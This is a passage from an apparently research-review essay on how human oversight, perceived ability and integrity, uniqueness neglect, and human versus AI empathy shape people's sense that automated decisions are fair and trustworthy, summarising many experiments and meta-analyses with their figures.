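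Staff involvement raised perceived fairness by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, but the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.3 points.

Yurrita and colleagues count this as supervisory control, which would explain why it had so little effect. But the staff considered every case, unlike the bank employee, who saw only the difficult ones. The description doesn't make clear whether the staff could overturn the algorithm's decision, so some participants may have thought their review was a formality, while others presumably imagined a role much like the civil servant's in the holiday rental experiment. If having a human look at every case were enough to make a procedure seem much fairer, some of that effect should have shown up here.

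The role of the staff may have seemed minor to workers compared with whether they had passed or failed. Those who were told that they had failed rated the procedure about a full point less fair than those who had passed.

The same experiment also fits poorly with the error-catching account. Participants saw a table of error rates, which for some of them showed a badly biased algorithm, with errors for 10.7% of women but only 2.6% of men. These participants rated the procedure about 0.4 points less fair. If people count on humans to catch errors, the bias should have worried participants less when staff considered each case, but Wang and colleagues found no clear sign of this. However, the estimate is imprecise, and participants may have thought the error rates already reflected the staff's corrections.

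Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, asked 109 Dutch public employees about managerial decisions of varying complexity. Yurrita and colleagues describe this study as advisory control, with a human evaluating the algorithm's output, when they review earlier research, but they group it with the studies of supervisory control when they explain their own results. The first description is probably better because it is more specific.

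Nagtegaal's study suggests that advisory control doesn't always help. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's summary, employees thought a human was fairer than an algorithm for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, but less fair for simple tasks. A combination of the two was rated in between and was not statistically different from a human alone. For simple tasks, adding a human to the algorithm may therefore have made the decision seem slightly less fair. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed modest differences, but it seems plausible that people value the human's final say mainly where they doubt that a machine can do the job.

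The kind of control probably matters, but it can't fully explain the difference between the two experiments. Even high involvement gained only 0.56 points in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, less than half of what the civil servant gained. Part of the reason may be that the holiday rental experiment compared the civil servant with an AI working alone, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared a powerful human with a powerless one. If the powerless human also reassured people a little, the gap between those two would be smaller.

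The questions also differed, and Yurrita and colleagues name differences in method as a second possible explanation. Before rating fairness, their participants answered 17 questions about how able, well-meaning and principled the decision-maker was, and explained their answers in writing. Doing this will make anyone think hard about who makes the decision. In the loan experiment, the fairness questions were about things like whether Kim had a say or could get the decision corrected, which an employee who sees only some of the applications hardly affects.

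An experiment could separate these explanations by testing both kinds of control in the same story, with an AI working alone as the comparison. Until then, the safest reading is that people give a human substantial credit for deciding every case in some settings, but little or none for stepping in occasionally.

### Which beliefs about the decision-maker go with fairness?

A human who decides every case could seem more competent, kinder or more principled than a machine. In the holiday rental experiment, Yurrita and colleagues measured these beliefs as perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Perceived fairness was 0.42 points higher for each additional point of ability and 0.63 points higher for each additional point of integrity, among people who gave the same ratings on the other two measures. Benevolence made no detectable difference.

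The result for ability fits the error-catching account, but not perfectly. The questions on ability covered how well the decision-maker adapts to changing conditions as well as how well it processes data, so a civil servant could score highly for flexibility rather than for spotting mistakes. Integrity is even harder to reduce to accuracy, because a decision-maker can be accurate but unprincipled. This agrees with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that people's dislike of machine decisions has little to do with expected accuracy.

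It is less clear why a civil servant's involvement makes a decision seem more principled. Of the 21 people interviewed, 20 judged integrity by the basis for the decision. They wanted to know which rule an owner had broken rather than hear that a rental was probably illegal. Yet in the experiment, an AI that checked rules scored no higher on integrity overall than one that calculated probabilities. Integrity ratings also depended slightly on whether participants agreed with the city's policy on holiday rentals, not only on who made the decision.

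Yurrita and colleagues also used mediation analysis to test whether these beliefs explain why the civil servant made the process seem fairer. The indirect effect was 1.40 points through ability and 1.23 points through integrity. The civil servant's total effect was only 1.25 points, so each belief appears to explain practically all of it, but they can't both do so independently. The researchers tested the beliefs one at a time, and since the civil servant raised both, each analysis probably credited one belief with some of the other's effect. The results are compatible with the effect coming mostly through ability, mostly through integrity, or from a general good impression that raises both.

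The same overlap makes it risky to dismiss benevolence. People who think an official cares about them may also think the official is principled, so a statistical model that includes both beliefs can leave little for benevolence to explain. Participants didn't see the civil servant as kind, either. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated benevolence at an average of −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 with the civil servant. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that people felt at the city's mercy because an owner can't take their case to a different authority, or that they found the warning too harsh whoever sent it.

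Benevolence could well matter more in other settings. Yurrita and colleagues discuss earlier research on employees and their managers, in which benevolence was linked to fairness and ability was not a significant predictor. Employees deal with a manager every day, while a property owner may only get a letter from the civil servant.

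## Do people think humans judge individual cases better?

People may think an official is more able than an AI because they think humans are better at judging individual cases. They could believe that the task takes intuition or subjective judgement, which machines lack, or that a machine will fail to account for something about the particular person. People may hold only one of these beliefs about a given task. Working out the dose of a drug is mostly arithmetic, but a patient may still worry that the AI's calculation leaves out her kidney trouble. Judging a singing contest takes taste, but hardly anyone wants the judges to consider each singer's circumstances.

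Most experiments on these beliefs compare a human with a machine, and few test the two working together. They can show where people think a machine falls short, but usually not whether they think a human overseer would make up for it.

### Tasks that seem to need intuition

In September 2016, Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, asked 228 American Mechanical Turk workers about decisions that managers make. Each worker read about one of four decisions, made either by a human manager or by an algorithm without any human involvement:

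- A factory assigns an employee to check a machine part, based on how often parts have broken down.
- A coffee shop calls an employee in to work, based on how many customers it expects.
- A technology company picks applicants for interviews, based on their CVs and personal statements.
- A call centre evaluates an employee, based on the content and tone of his calls.

Lee classed assigning and scheduling work as mechanical tasks, and hiring and evaluating people as human tasks. In a pilot survey, 21 people broadly agreed. They thought algorithms would be slightly better at the mechanical tasks and managers better at the human ones. The table shows the average ratings in the main experiment, on scales from 1 to 7.

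| Decision | Type of task | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory work | Mechanical | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling a shift | Mechanical | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing applicants | Human | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating calls | Human | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The manager's lead over the algorithm was very large for the human tasks, but any difference for the mechanical tasks could easily be due to chance. That doesn't show that people saw the two as equals on mechanical tasks, because only about 60 people rated each decision and the manager scored higher on fairness in all four decisions. But the contrast between the two types of task is far too big to be due to chance. It also fits the German survey by Kern and colleagues, in which full automation fell furthest behind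 in decisions about jobs and early release from prison.

Lee had predicted that people would find the algorithm fairer at the human tasks, since subjective judgement gives a manager more room for favouritism. A few participants made this point. Many more thought that a hiring algorithm would look for key phrases and miss good candidates, or that a computer couldn't understand how a person talks to a customer, a doubt that was more reasonable in 2016 than it is today.

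Most people said they trusted the managers because the decision was part of the manager's job, so the manager was presumably qualified to make it. Their reasons had little to do with intuition. When they explained their trust ratings for the factory, some mentioned that the algorithm could have glitches, but nobody mentioned that a manager could make mistakes. People also rated the hiring manager's choice as fair, even though a manager with thousands of applicants to review has very little time to get a feeling for any of them. They may have been comparing the algorithm, which they viewed realistically, with an idealised human.

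People's preference for humans in subjective tasks also shows in which adverts they click on. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, ran online adverts for advice from a human or from an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the advert with the human and 0.5% on the one with the algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were nearly the same, at 1.8% and 1.6%. Clicking on an advert involves no commitment, but these people didn't know that their clicks were being used to study attitudes to AI.

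Dating and finance differ in more than how subjective they seem, so Castelo and colleagues also described a single task in different ways. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was nearly twice as high in the first group (0.41 against 0.22). Similarly, more people clicked on the dating advert for the algorithm when it presented data as the best way to choose whom to date, according to Boston University's summary of the research, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*.

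So it matters whether people think a task is subjective, and a sentence or two can change their minds. Their view of machines can also change. The gap in the stock task nearly disappeared among participants who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions.

### When people get what they want

Most vignettes on this subject leave out whether the decision goes in favor of the people it affects, which they care about a great deal. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, included this factor in an online experiment at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt. The 929 participants were roughly representative of German adults in age, gender and education.

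Participants believed that they and 40 other people were testing an AI system that would allocate tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. For each of these, they first rated the allocation task from 0 ("entirely human task") to 100 ("entirely mechanical task"). They then entered their preferences, sat through a simulated wait for the others, and learned whether they had got what they wanted. The other people and the AI did not exist, and each participant got the desired result in half of the cases, chosen at random.

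Whether people got what they wanted predicted their reactions better than anything else in the experiment. Those who did rated the AI as fairer and more trustworthy, and were more willing to accept its decision and use it again. They also rated the procedure as fairer, although it was the same for winners and losers.

People who saw an allocation task as more mechanical trusted the AI more and thought its procedure was fairer. The Bayes factor for the link with fairness was about 2,400, and the evidence for trust was similarly strong. (A Bayes factor measures how sure we can be that a link exists, not how strong it is.) The type of task mattered less to how fair people found the outcome if they had got what they wanted, perhaps because few people question a decision in their favour. But it mattered about equally for winners and losers when they judged how fair the procedure was and how much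 they trusted the AI. Esch and colleagues also varied how much they explained about the AI, from nothing to a diagram of a neural network, and this made no difference.

Participants disagreed widely about which tasks are human and which are mechanical. The average ratings of the four allocations all fell between 44 and 50, close to the middle of the scale, with standard deviations of 27 to 29 points. A hospital or council therefore can't simply look up which decisions need a human to reassure people.

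People rated the tasks before they learned the outcome, so disappointment can't have affected those ratings. But Esch and colleagues didn't randomise how people saw the tasks, and somebody who likes AI may call a task mechanical and also rate the AI highly. The experiment also had no human decision-maker. People who saw a task as human might have preferred an official, or been just as unhappy about not getting a kindergarten place.

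A recent experiment suggests that a subjective task isn't always enough to put people off AI. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. However, people can judge an answer by reading it, while a rejected job applicant usually can't check whether the rejection was right.

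### The worry about being an exception

Uniqueness neglect, the belief that a machine will overlook what is particular about one's own case, could explain why most of the hospital patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues wanted a doctor to have the last word over an equally accurate AI. A patient can accept that an AI is right about 90% of patients and still expect to be one of the other 10%. (Most patients who expect this must be wrong, but none of them can tell in advance who they are.)

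The main evidence is *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), a long series of experiments. It includes the one in which fewer people signed up for a free stress diagnosis if a computer would make it. Several of the experiments showed that people prefer human care when other things are equal. In one, participants would pay more to switch from a computer to an equally accurate doctor than to switch the other way.

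Longoni and colleagues then measured uniqueness neglect by asking people how concerned they were that the provider would overlook their unique characteristics and circumstances. A mediation analysis suggested that this concern explains the reluctance to use AI. The reluctance was also stronger among people who saw themselves as more different from others.

Neither result is conclusive, because the researchers didn't randomise how unique people felt or how concerned they were. It is more convincing that the reluctance went away when the researchers changed the situation:

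- When they described the AI's care as personalised, participants were no longer reluctant to use it.
- When the care was for somebody else, the reluctance disappeared as well. People apparently don't worry as much that a stranger's case is special.
- When the AI only supported a human doctor, who made the decision, people were happy to use it.

The last result bears most directly on why a human's presence raises trust, because patients were no longer reluctant when the AI only advised a doctor. But patients may also expect sympathy from a doctor, or want someone to complain to, so the experiment can't show that they wanted the doctor because they thought an AI would overlook what is unique about them.

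The experiment on personalised care is better evidence for that, since no human was involved. If a description can remove the worry without adding a human, an AI that seems to take people's details into account should also be able to gain some of the trust they place in a human overseer. But the word "personalised" may also have made the AI sound better in other ways, such as more modern or more expensive.

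The result about other people's care is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, whose participants wanted roughly the same procedures for themselves as for the general public. Perhaps people feel more unique as patients than as suspects or applicants. Patients' bodies and medical histories do differ, and an unusual symptom can change which treatment is right. People may think that police searches and school admissions should be handled the same way for everyone.

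### Do patients prefer a better machine?

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, argued that the data from Longoni and colleagues show that people prefer a doctor only when the doctor is at least as accurate as the AI, and that the original paper obscured this. If they are right, the preference will matter less as AI improves.

The dispute is about three experiments with the same design, on screening for skin cancer, assessing a possible emergency and implanting a pacemaker. Participants rated their preference between two providers from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored the second provider. The first provider was always human. The second was either a human or a computer, and performed as well as the first, slightly better or much better.

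Average ratings were between 4.64 and 5.25 when the computer performed slightly better than the human, and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it performed much better. All of these are above 4, and Pezzo and Beckstead calculated that the differences from 4 are unlikely to be due to chance. So on average people chose the better computer over the worse doctor. Performance also had two to three times as large an effect as whether the second provider was human.

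Longoni and colleagues had nevertheless written that participants resisted medical AI even when it was clearly superior. They meant that a better computer attracted people less than an equally good human did. If one doctor is right 80% of the time and an alternative is right 90% of the time, people will prefer the alternative, but more strongly if it is another doctor than if it is a computer.

In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), Longoni and colleagues said they had never claimed that people always reject AI. "Compensatory" means that a good feature can make up for a bad one, so high enough accuracy or a low enough price can outweigh the dislike of a machine. They pointed to their conjoint experiment, in which people chose between human and robotic providers that were 81%, 84% or 87% accurate and cost $20,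 $40 or $60. The type of provider influenced people's choices most, accuracy almost as much and price far less.

This ranking depends on the numbers the researchers picked. Accuracy varied by only six percentage points, and it would surely have mattered more if some providers had been right only half the time. Participants also disagreed a lot. The weight they gave to a robotic provider averaged −29.8, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If these weights follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of the participants preferred the robot.

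Both sides now agree about the facts. In a further comment, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) welcomed the clarification but warned that readers would go on citing the research as if accuracy didn't matter. Their complaint seems fair, since someone who read only the original summary of the three experiments could easily get the wrong idea. Uniqueness neglect is still a consideration, but only one of several. It may be weaker in real life, because hospitals rarely tell patients how often each provider is right, or stronger, because the patients are really ill.

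### Being reduced to a percentage

Some people object to statistical decisions even when they don't consider themselves exceptions. For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a British city about automated decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. All the decisions went against the person concerned, and most came with an explanation, such as how people of the same age and gender had fared or what had happened to a similar past customer.

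The title comes from a participant who complained that the decision ignored a man's actual ability and success. Another said that it may be unfair to compare someone with other people, because "he isn't the same person". A third accepted the refusal of a loan to someone with existing debts, reasoning that the applicant's own record had shown he couldn't repay. That refusal also relies on a statistical prediction, but the prediction uses what the applicant did rather than what similar people did. At least some people seem to object to being judged by the behaviour of others.

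A human wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Binns and colleagues didn't ask about human decision-makers, and a loan officer who turned people down because of their age group would presumably annoy the same participants. Some complaints amounted to requests for more data. One participant thought the bank should also look at the credit score, and another suggested asking more questions or making the algorithm more complicated.

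In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, an article about personnel decisions, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) describe a related problem they call "algorithmic reductionism". This is the perception that an algorithm reduces people to what it can count and leaves out qualitative information and context. Suppose a saleswoman sold little last year because she spent most of her time training new colleagues. If she thinks an algorithm uses only the sales figures, she will find its evaluation unfair even if it is free of prejudice. She doesn't have to feel unique to think so, since her complaint is about the kind of information that goes into the decision, and all her colleagues could share it.

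Several of Lee's participants made this complaint about the hiring algorithm. One wrote that an applicant might have the perfect personality for the job, but that a program couldn't judge this because "it is not quantifiable". The belief was probably more accurate when "algorithm" meant a formula that adds up points. A current language model can read a personal statement, or a colleague's note about who trained the new staff, and take it into account. People may not know this, or may not believe that the model understands what it reads.

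Experiments on judgements about people, such as which students to admit, in *How information processing style shapes people's algorithm adoption* provide more direct evidence that people's reluctance to rely on algorithms depends on what information they think a decision needs. The proposed explanation is that people consider algorithms good at applying general propositions ("students with high grades tend to do well") and human experts good at using information about the specific case. When the experiments made the general propositions seem more important, people became less averse to relying on the algorithm.

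### How well do both beliefs hold up across studies?

Researchers have found both "AI aversion", a preference for humans, and "AI appreciation", a preference for AI. Qin and colleagues proposed an explanation in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans and the decision doesn't seem to need personalisation, and that otherwise they prefer a human.

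The results fit this proposal. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. Elsewhere they preferred humans by 0.50, a medium effect. For example, people favour AI for detecting fraud but not for therapy or job interviews, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025).

The table shows the two conditions separately. Its figures come from the supplement to the meta-analysis and leave out eight extreme results. A positive number means people preferred AI, and a negative number means they preferred humans.

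| | Personalisation seems unnecessary | Personalisation seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable than humans | −0.47 | −0.36 |

When AI seems more capable than humans, people mildly prefer it for decisions that don't need personalisation, but prefer humans by a somewhat larger margin for decisions that do. We would expect this if people worry about uniqueness neglect, and it means that accuracy alone often won't make them prefer AI. When AI seems less capable, people prefer humans anyway, and the need for personalisation doesn't strengthen that preference.

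The belief that some tasks need intuition has less support as a separate explanation. Qin and colleagues also had people rate how much each decision involves emotions. Where AI seemed more capable, people were about neutral or slightly in favour of it for both emotional (+0.18) and unemotional decisions (+0.07). Where AI seemed less capable, they preferred humans by about half a standard deviation for both kinds. How much logical reasoning a decision involves didn't predict a preference for AI either.

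So people may avoid AI for emotional or subjective tasks mainly because they think it will do them badly. Lee's experiment is compatible with this, since its pilot survey checked which tasks were "human" by asking whether a manager or an algorithm would do them better. This belief would also explain why participants in the stock experiment relied more on the algorithm after reading about machines that make music. If so, the preference for humans in such tasks should shrink as people see AI do them well, unless they also want empathy from a person.

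The table supports only cautious conclusions. Coders rather than participants rated how capable AI seemed and how much personalisation each decision needed, according to an MIT Sloan article on the research. Therapy and fraud detection also differ in many other ways, and nobody randomised them. The results vary a lot within each group too. Even where both conditions for preferring AI held, Qin and colleagues' estimates imply that a new study could quite easily find a slight preference for humans.

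The studies are also old by AI standards. The articles in the meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so nearly all participants answered before ChatGPT was released. Many tasks have probably moved from the bottom row of the table to the top since then. If the pattern still holds, the need for personalisation should now decide more cases, because people have less reason to refuse AI for lack of ability.

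Another meta-analysis from the same year also found that context matters a lot. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average preference for humans over AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They say this preference is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

### Personal consideration or equal treatment?

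People who want a decision to take account of their circumstances usually also want the same rules to apply to everyone, and they can't always have both. One example is Riley, the employee in Lee's coffee shop story. On a busy day the shop needs one more person for the afternoon, and both Riley and a colleague, whom we can call Dana, are off. An algorithm calls in whoever has worked fewer hours that week. Riley has worked 20 hours and Dana 24, so it calls Riley, who lives an hour away and has promised to drive his mother to the hospital.

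One of Lee's participants objected that the algorithm wouldn't have information about how far Riley had to travel or what he had planned for the day. Another thought the algorithm was probably more impartial than a person but might not account for Riley being under more stress than other employees.

Now suppose a human manager decides. She knows about the hospital appointment, so she calls Dana. Riley gets personal consideration he wouldn't have gotten from a machine. But Dana has already worked more hours, and perhaps has a sick child at home but doesn't talk about family at work. From Dana's point of view, the algorithm was fairer than losing the afternoon because the manager happened to know about Riley's mother.

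Riley and Dana can both appeal to procedural fairness. Accuracy and openness to people's input favour the manager, while consistency and lack of bias favour the algorithm. A questionnaire that averages ratings of these four qualities could give the manager and the algorithm the same score, even though they have different strengths.

The coffee shop could avoid some of the conflict by asking all employees about travel time and other commitments, and having the algorithm weigh the answers the same way for everyone. Riley and Dana would then get personal consideration under equal rules, which is roughly what "personalised" AI is meant to offer. But nobody can list every good reason in advance, so sooner or later an employee will have one that isn't on the form, and someone will have to decide whether it counts.

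Letting the manager overrule the algorithm solves that problem but brings back the other one, because she will make exceptions for people whose reasons she hears and believes. Participants in the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues may have noticed this, since they rated the procedure with human oversight as slightly less consistent and slightly more biased. People also seem more open to machines when they think about human prejudice. Lehigh University's *To Get Patients to Accept Medical AI, Remind Them of Human Biases* reports that such a reminder may make reluctant patients more open to medical AI. An employee who gets on well with the manager has good reason to want her involved, while one she tends to overlook may be better off with the rule.

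## Does empathy count for more when it comes from a human?

When Riley's manager gives him the afternoon off to drive his mother to the hospital, the manager may also feel for him, and Riley may value that sympathy separately from the time off. An algorithm that accounts for family commitments could give him the same afternoon, but few people would think it felt anything. This difference could explain some of the trust people place in human decision-makers.

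Psychologists often divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels, emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is caring about the person and wanting to help. Language models can write messages that express all three. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review by the psychologist Desmond Ong and colleagues, concludes that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, but that they rate a text as less empathic if they think it comes from AI and still prefer human empathy.

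### How empathic does AI sound?

People usually find AI's replies more empathic than humans' when they don't know who wrote them. In one study, medical professionals compared doctors' and an AI's answers to questions on an online forum, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and also found the AI's answers more empathic (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*). In a meta-analysis, AI's advantage in short empathic messages was 0.55 standard deviations, a medium effect (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*).

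In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared AI with stronger competition than doctors answering strangers on a forum, who may not try very hard to sound warm. In four experiments, 556 people rated AI's replies as more compassionate than selected human replies, including some by crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each reply. Shi and colleagues review earlier research which found that paying people to write better replies doesn't close the gap either.

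AI's empathic replies follow a formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compares 3,265 replies by six models with 1,290 replies by people. Between 83% and 90% of the AI replies fit a single sequence of moves, such as validating the person's feelings and paraphrasing what they said, while the human replies are more varied. People can't notice this from one reply but might if they get similar replies every week, so experiments with single messages could overstate how empathic AI seems in the long run.

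### What changes when people know the source?

Researchers isolate the effect of the source by showing people the same kind of text under different labels. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine such studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply supposedly written by either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote every reply. Participants who thought a human had written to them found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it.

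The effect in that first study was fairly small, at 0.34 standard deviations. Dora Zhao of Stanford University repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants, and found an effect of 0.47. In Zhao (2025), *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, the AI label made the reply seem somewhat less empathetic, but even the people who thought an AI had written it rated its empathy above 8 out of 10 on average.

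In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a reply and who participants were told wrote it. Participants described a difficult situation they were facing and received a reply from a human or from Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when told the reply came from AI. The uncomfortable implication is that an organisation that wanted its clients to feel heard would do best to present AI's replies as a human's.

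The label matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or concern. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated the understanding replies almost the same under both labels, but found the other two kinds more empathic when they thought a human had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern. The gap between the labels was clear for emotional and motivational empathy, but smaller for cognitive empathy, where it could have been due to chance.

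Research on mind perception, the study of what mental abilities people attribute to others, offers an explanation. Gray, Gray and Wegner found in 2007 that people judge minds along two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions. Experience is the capacity to feel emotions and sensations, such as fear and pain. People credit machines with some agency but almost no experience, as Bigman and Gray (2018) explain in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. People can therefore believe a machine that writes "it makes sense that you're angry", which requires only some understanding, but not one that writes "my heart aches for you", which requires the capacity to feel.

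Labels make less difference in some experiments. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no clear effect on the advice's perceived quality or on any of the three kinds of empathy. The label may have been too easy to miss, since the researchers excluded another 288 people who couldn't recall their instructions. In the second experiment, 500 people saw the label on every page. They rated advice with a human label higher for quality (3.91 against 3.60 on a five-point scale) and for emotional empathy (3.41 against 3.08). Whichever label they saw, they thought the advice the AI had actually written was better than the human advice and showed more understanding and concern.

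These participants, like those of Ovsyannikova and colleagues, were judging advice meant for somebody else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants had just told someone about their own troubles. It seems plausible that people care more about who is listening when they are the ones talking. Similarly, Longoni and colleagues found that people were less reluctant to use medical AI when the care was for another person. A decision subject is in the position of the person talking, so the experiments with larger label effects are probably more relevant.

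### Whom do people choose?

In the four studies by Wenger and colleagues, people chose whether to get a reply from a human or an AI, and then received the reply they chose. In the first three, they imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth, 148 people wrote about six situations from their own lives. Across the studies, people chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time.

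Yet participants rated the AI's replies as more empathic in every study. The gap was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where student research assistants wrote the human replies. It was 0.18 points in the third, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other people whose replies had been picked for their quality. When the replies addressed people's own situations, the gap was 0.26 points. Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox, because people prefer empathy from a human but rate the AI's replies more highly.

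The preference for humans is real but weak. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. The ratings are also hard to compare, because people rated only the replies they had asked for, and they may have sent different kinds of problems to the human and to the AI.

Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning chat partners at random. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger, but their choice didn't affect which one they got for a five-minute text chat. Among the 944 people in the analysis, AI was rated clearly higher than the human only by those who had wanted AI. People who wanted a human but got AI found the chat about as empathic and enjoyable as people who talked to a human did, and were somewhat more satisfied. In an automated check, the AI's replies were equally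 empathic whichever partner people had wanted, so the difference lay in how people experienced them.

This partly explains why AI does so well in other studies. Some people like AI's support a lot, and they raise the average.

Unlike Wenger and colleagues' participants, most of these people chose AI, with shares between 63% and 76% in the three studies where Shi and colleagues offered this choice. They expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgmental, and the difference in expected judgment was bigger. A live chat with a stranger probably feels more exposing than reading a single reply. At the start of a separate study with OpenAI, 82.1% of people said they would talk to a human about personal issues and 25.4% said they would talk to an AI. People could choose both options, and the question mentioned only "a human", so many were presumably thinking of a friend or a therapist.

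How much a human's empathy counts depends a great deal on who the human is. This could matter for decisions such as who gets benefits, where the official is a stranger whose job is to judge the applicant. Someone who is ashamed of their debts may find it easier to explain them to a machine, even if a human would be kinder.

Preferences also change with use. After five minutes with an AI, 70.1% of people would choose an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5% after five minutes with a human. In the study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Among those told to discuss personal topics, the share who would choose AI for personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those who discussed impersonal topics, both shares barely changed.

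That last result may explain why surveys about news or public decisions show no drop in the demand for humans as AI spreads. People seem to become more comfortable with AI for the specific tasks they have used it for, and few have used it to get a diagnosis or a verdict. But the result comes from a questionnaire, and nobody checked whom participants turned to afterwards.

### Effort, concern and forwarded messages

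Human empathy might be worth more because it takes effort. The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, has argued that people who receive it learn from that effort that they matter to somebody. An AI can reply to everyone at once without giving anything up.

The best evidence that empathy counts for more from a human comes from a study in which Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a human. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that many chose to wait, and some waited just to have a human read their story, without getting any reply. This last group wanted somebody to know what had happened to them, since with no reply coming, they can't have been after better wording.

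People's ratings of effort fit the argument less well. In the second study by Wenger and colleagues, a human reply scored 1.00 point higher on empathy for each additional point of effort participants thought had gone into it. For AI replies, the increase was only 0.59 points, so human effort seems to count for more. But participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. If they valued effort above all, they should have chosen the AI more often.

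People may have answered as if the AI were a person, and rated how much work such a reply would have taken. Or they may care less about effort than about concern, which a human can show in two clumsy sentences. Wenger and colleagues found some signs of this, since AI replies did not reliably score higher than high-quality human replies on how authentic they felt or how connected people felt to the writer.

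Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, focus on how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, and argue that these expressions could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls. On this view, a lonely person who feels better after talking to a chatbot has gained something, whether or not the chatbot cares. That may well be right about comfort, but it is less convincing about trust, because a patient who relies on her doctor's concern expects the doctor to act on it later, for example by chasing up a lost test result.

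Suppose a doctor at BetterTogether gets a worried message from a patient, has DocBot write a kind reply, and sends it under her own name. If the patient never finds out, he will probably credit her for its kindness. Rubin and colleagues' experiments show this quite directly, because everyone who thought a human had written their reply was reading AI text.

Patients may suspect that AI helped, though. The more Rubin and colleagues' participants believed that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, the less empathic and supportive they found it. Nobody had prompted this suspicion. It may have lowered the ratings, but people may also have suspected AI because the reply already seemed hollow. Zhao's replication pointed in the same direction, but its sample was so small that the result could easily be due to chance. Zhao also wonders whether people now mind less when others use AI to help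 them write.

Disclosing AI's help may not preserve the doctor's advantage, since Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that advice labelled "human + AI" seemed no more empathic than advice labelled "AI". That label doesn't specify what the human did. A doctor who reads the patient's message, thinks about it and uses DocBot to find the right words still gives her some of what people in the waiting experiment wanted, unlike a doctor who forwards the reply without reading her message.

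AI can also help people express concern they already feel. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which AI suggestions helped people write more empathic replies to others seeking support. Those who had found it hard to respond with empathy improved the most. But if everybody writes this way, a warm message will be weak evidence of how much the sender cares. Perry warns in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow".

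### Does a decision-maker need feelings?

In all of these experiments, people wanted support and nobody was making a decision about them, so the results can't show that empathy makes people accept a loan refusal or trust a diagnosis. A patient may want a doctor to comfort her but an AI to read her scan.

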